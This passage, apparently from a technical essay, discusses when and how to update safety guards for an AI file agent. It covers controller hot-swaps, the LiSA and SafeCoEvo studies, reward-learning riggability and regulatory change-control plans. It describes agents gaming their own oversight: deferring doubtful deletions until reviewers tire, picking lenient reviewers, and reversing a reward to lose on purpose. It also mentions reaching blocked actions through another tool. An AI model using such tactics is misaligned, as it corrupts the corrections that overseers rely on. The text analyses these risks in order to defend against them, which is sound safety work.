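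The main result of the journal version, *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020), is that the synthesised controller guarantees both a safe update and progress towards it. It must work from any state the old controller might be in at the swap, since nobody knows in advance when the computation will finish. For a related class of specifications, *Dynamic Update for Synthesized GR(1) Controllers* gives a sound and complete method that uses a "bridge-controller" to get from the old behaviour to the new.

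The usual transition requirement is that at least one of the two rules is always in force:

$$\Theta_\emptyset=\Box(\neg\text{OldStopped}\lor\text{NewStarted})$$

In one of the drone examples, the controller delays switching to new rules. The drone is carrying two packages to location C when its instructions change. The new delivery rules forbid dropping either package at C, where the drone would pick up a third, and a new weight limit forbids carrying all three. The controller therefore follows the old rules for one more stop, drops off the two packages, picks up the third, and only then switches.

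In another example, $\Theta_\emptyset$ makes the update impossible. A drone patrols the left side of a small grid, and the right side is a no-fly zone. The new mission swaps the two sides, so the drone breaks one mission's rule wherever it is. Dropping the transition requirement would make the update possible, but the drone could then do anything between the two missions. Zudaire and colleagues instead allow a gap in which neither rule applies and require the drone to stay in the bottom two cells until the new rule starts. With this requirement, the tool finds a controller.

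The archive move needs a transition requirement for a different reason. The old and new rules don't conflict, because an agent that deletes nothing breaks neither of them. Under $\Theta_\emptyset$ alone, the controller could switch at once and leave the links pointing at the unsigned copy. By default, Zudaire and colleagues also drop the old mission's unfinished obligations when the new controller takes over, since otherwise a drone could never abandon a delivery. A designer who wants the agent to tidy up before it moves on has to say so, for example with

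$$\Theta=\Box(\text{startNew}\Rightarrow\text{LinksOK})\;\land\;\Box(\text{Swapped}\Rightarrow\neg\text{DeleteSigned})$$

*LinksOK* means that links open the original wherever it still exists, and *Swapped* is true from the hot swap onwards. The agent then has to point the links for file 61 back at the contract before the new rule can start, and it can't delete the contract in the meantime.

The old rules still apply while the tool computes the new controller. In one scenario, the drone reaches C and delivers its packages under the old mission during the computation. A file agent could delete the contract in far less time than that computation takes, so the guard should block the step first and work out the cleanup afterwards.

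The method also needs a model of everything the environment can do. Building one is feasible for a program that moves files in three fixed steps, but not for a language-model agent that writes its own commands. An easier substitute would be to give each task its own procedure for stopping safely, which a person approves together with the task.

### Updating after each task or once a day

LiSA, the guard that keeps written rules for a language model, avoids most mid-task changes by updating at the end of each day. It rebuilds its set of broad rules instead of adding to the old one. Kim and colleagues argue that a list that only grows would fill up with overlapping rules and depend on the order in which reports arrived. During the rebuild, LiSA groups rules with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, with its wording unchanged. That rule receives the group's combined starting counts,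 which are the numbers of reports for and against each rule when LiSA first wrote it.

LiSA treats evidence from later use more strictly. While a rule is in use, feedback adds to the counts for or against it, but a rebuild keeps these later counts only if the rule's wording stays exactly the same. Kim and colleagues reason that evidence about one rule is unreliable for judging another, even one that sounds similar.

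This is a sensible precaution when the evidence supports the rule, but it can also discard objections. Suppose a rule that allows deletions starts with five supporting reports and no objections, which gives it a score of 0.61, above the threshold of 0.55. One objection during use lowers the score to 0.48, and LiSA stops using the rule. If a later rebuild replaces it with a similar but reworded rule, the objection no longer counts, and the score returns to at least 0.61. The objection stays in LiSA's case record and may produce a narrow rule against such deletions, but LiSA can again use the broad rule that allows them. It would be more cautious to carry objections over to any similar rule, but carry support over only when the wording is the same.

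*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a set of written safety materials and a separate guard model. A language model may revise the materials after every task, while the guard model is retrained only after hundreds of tasks. Every revision applies only to later tasks, so the rules never change during a task.

The materials include lessons from past failures, permission boundaries, step-by-step procedures and a *guard policy*, which explains how the agent should interpret the guard model's verdicts. A single failure can justify a new lesson, but a new procedure needs at least three tasks with the same problem. The language model may not change the guard policy based on only one false positive or false negative. This matches the earlier argument that one verdict isn't enough to show that the categories are wrong. However, a wrong lesson from a single failure can still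 affect many later tasks.

These limits are only instructions in a prompt. The program that checks each revision examines its structure but doesn't replay earlier tasks, so it wouldn't detect a new lesson that causes the agent to make a mistake on a decision it used to get right.

Over a stream of 1,024 simulated tasks, the system with no updates had an unsafe outcome in 28.4 per cent of them. Revising the written materials reduced this to 18.0 per cent, and retraining the guard model halfway through reduced it to 14.0 per cent. The results on new tasks were more mixed:

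| Version | Unsafe, ordinary tasks | Completed, ordinary tasks | Unsafe, under attack | Completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 17% | 73% | 20% | 2% |
| Written materials updated | 23% | 67% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Guard model also retrained on the full stream | 17% | 72% | 0% | 85% |

The updates were very effective against deliberate attacks, but on ordinary tasks they did not help and may have done harm. With only 100 ordinary tasks, the rise from 17 to 23 per cent could be due to chance. In all these experiments, the benchmark gave a verdict after every task, which is much better feedback than a user provides.

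A slower schedule also leaves time for testing. While retraining the guard model, Cheng and colleagues checked it regularly on 200 separate tasks. The unsafe rate fell from 18.5 to 6.6 per cent by the thirteenth pass through the data, then rose again, although training loss stayed low. They could choose the best version because none of the others had been deployed.

### When the agent affects its own corrections

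An agent that learns while it works can also influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed an agent that maximises a reward function while still learning what it is. The agent's *history* $h_n$ is everything it has done and observed over $n$ steps, and a learning process $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after each possible history. Since the history includes the agent's own actions, the agent may be able to steer these probabilities.

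The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history merely provides evidence about those facts. In symbols, there must be some fixed distribution $\eta$ over reward functions for each environment such that

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments. A weaker condition is that the agent can't shift the result on average. Write $e_\rho(h_n)$ for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h_n$. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point $h_m$ onwards, the expected value

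$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ that the agent could follow.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy *sacrifice reward with certainty*. A policy does this when another policy was sure to do better according to every reward function the agent might have learned.

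In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue. The mother will say banker, which is worth 10, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1. Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. A child who wants the highest reward under whatever answer it gets will ask the mother, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1. But asking the mother is worse by either standard, because it just subtracts 1 from the value of being a banker or a doctor.

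An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

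The file agent could bias the corrections it receives by choosing when to ask. In Anthropic's test, people refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. If the agent's score depends on how many deletions it completes, it scores higher by leaving the doubtful ones until late in the session. It might also send them to whichever reviewer objects less. If training rewards this habit, the agent can learn it without understanding why it works.

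An agent has no such incentive during use if its training has ended and a separate guard does the learning. But a milder form of the problem can occur without that incentive. Kim and colleagues point out that the evidence LiSA collects about a rule depends partly on its own earlier decisions about whether to use that rule, so a rule that never passes the threshold gets no further evidence from use.

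### Fixing the question in advance

Armstrong and colleagues' main remedy is to learn from what would have happened under a fixed policy. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it has a reason to write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

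In a small grid-world test with the two parents, both of whom would say "doctor" if asked, the ordinary agent avoided asking, remained formally undecided, and went for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but got −0.1 by the parents' standard. The corrected agent treated the mother's answer as right whether or not it asked her, so it went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and got 0.9.

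For a guard, the equivalent would be the verdict a file's owner would have given if a fixed program had asked in the morning, using a standard description. The guard can approximate this if a program picks the cases and reviewers at random and only those reviewers' verdicts can loosen a rule, though spontaneous objections could still add blocks. The agent would still influence which files come up, but not when, how or whom the program asks. SafeCoEvo also tells its language model, again only through a prompt, never to write a lesson that teaches the agent to bypass a safety mechanism, for instance by reaching a blocked action through another tool.

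Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". A guard that changes its categories in response to corrections is such a process. Their conclusion implies that there is an incentive to manipulate the corrections, but it does not establish how strong that incentive is, and random review can weaken it. Removing it completely would require settling nearly everything in advance, and corrections were used because nobody could do that.

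### Changes that regulators approve beforehand

Medical device regulators have looked for a compromise, because manufacturers can't correct a device's mistakes if they may never change it. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time, provided it follows the protocol.

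The EU's AI Act treats systems it classes as high-risk similarly. They need a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment don't count as substantial.

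An ordinary file-tidying agent would probably fall under neither set of rules, but its designer could borrow the idea and write a plan in advance. Under such a plan, the guard could split cells by file type, owner or signature, new blocks would apply immediately, and any loosening would require a clean random sample. A predicate that a language model writes after a user's remark is harder to plan for, because nobody knows beforehand what it will be. The designer could still specify which data the predicate may use and which tests it must pass.

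### The risk of waiting

The case for a quick update depends on how much harm the old category does in the meantime. Suppose it lets through $\lambda$ hazards an hour, and the next scheduled update is $T$ working hours away. An immediate update would interrupt $m$ tasks, each with probability $q$ of causing harm because it is half finished. If the harms are about equally serious, updating now is better when

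$$\lambda T>mq$$

Suppose the agent makes five deletions an hour in the faulty category and one in 100 is dangerous, so that $\lambda=0.05$. Waiting eight hours then adds 0.4 expected hazards. Interrupting three tasks with a 5 per cent risk each adds 0.15, so the guard should update immediately. If only one deletion in 1,000 is dangerous, waiting adds 0.04, and the guard should wait for the tasks to finish.

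$\lambda$ is rarely known, since a single complaint shows only that one deletion was wrong. But a guard can reduce $m$ by blocking only the steps that the new rule forbids. In the archive move, it would block the deletion of file 61 and ask a person about it, while the agent continues with the unsigned files and its other tasks. Interrupting one task instead of three lowers the loss from interruption to 0.05, so updating immediately is worthwhile even if only about one deletion in 800 is dangerous.

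When a correction reports a false alarm, $\lambda$ is zero, so there is time to finish the tasks in progress and test the looser rule. The guard should also keep the old rules in case the new ones turn out worse, though restoring them won't bring back a file the agent has already deleted.
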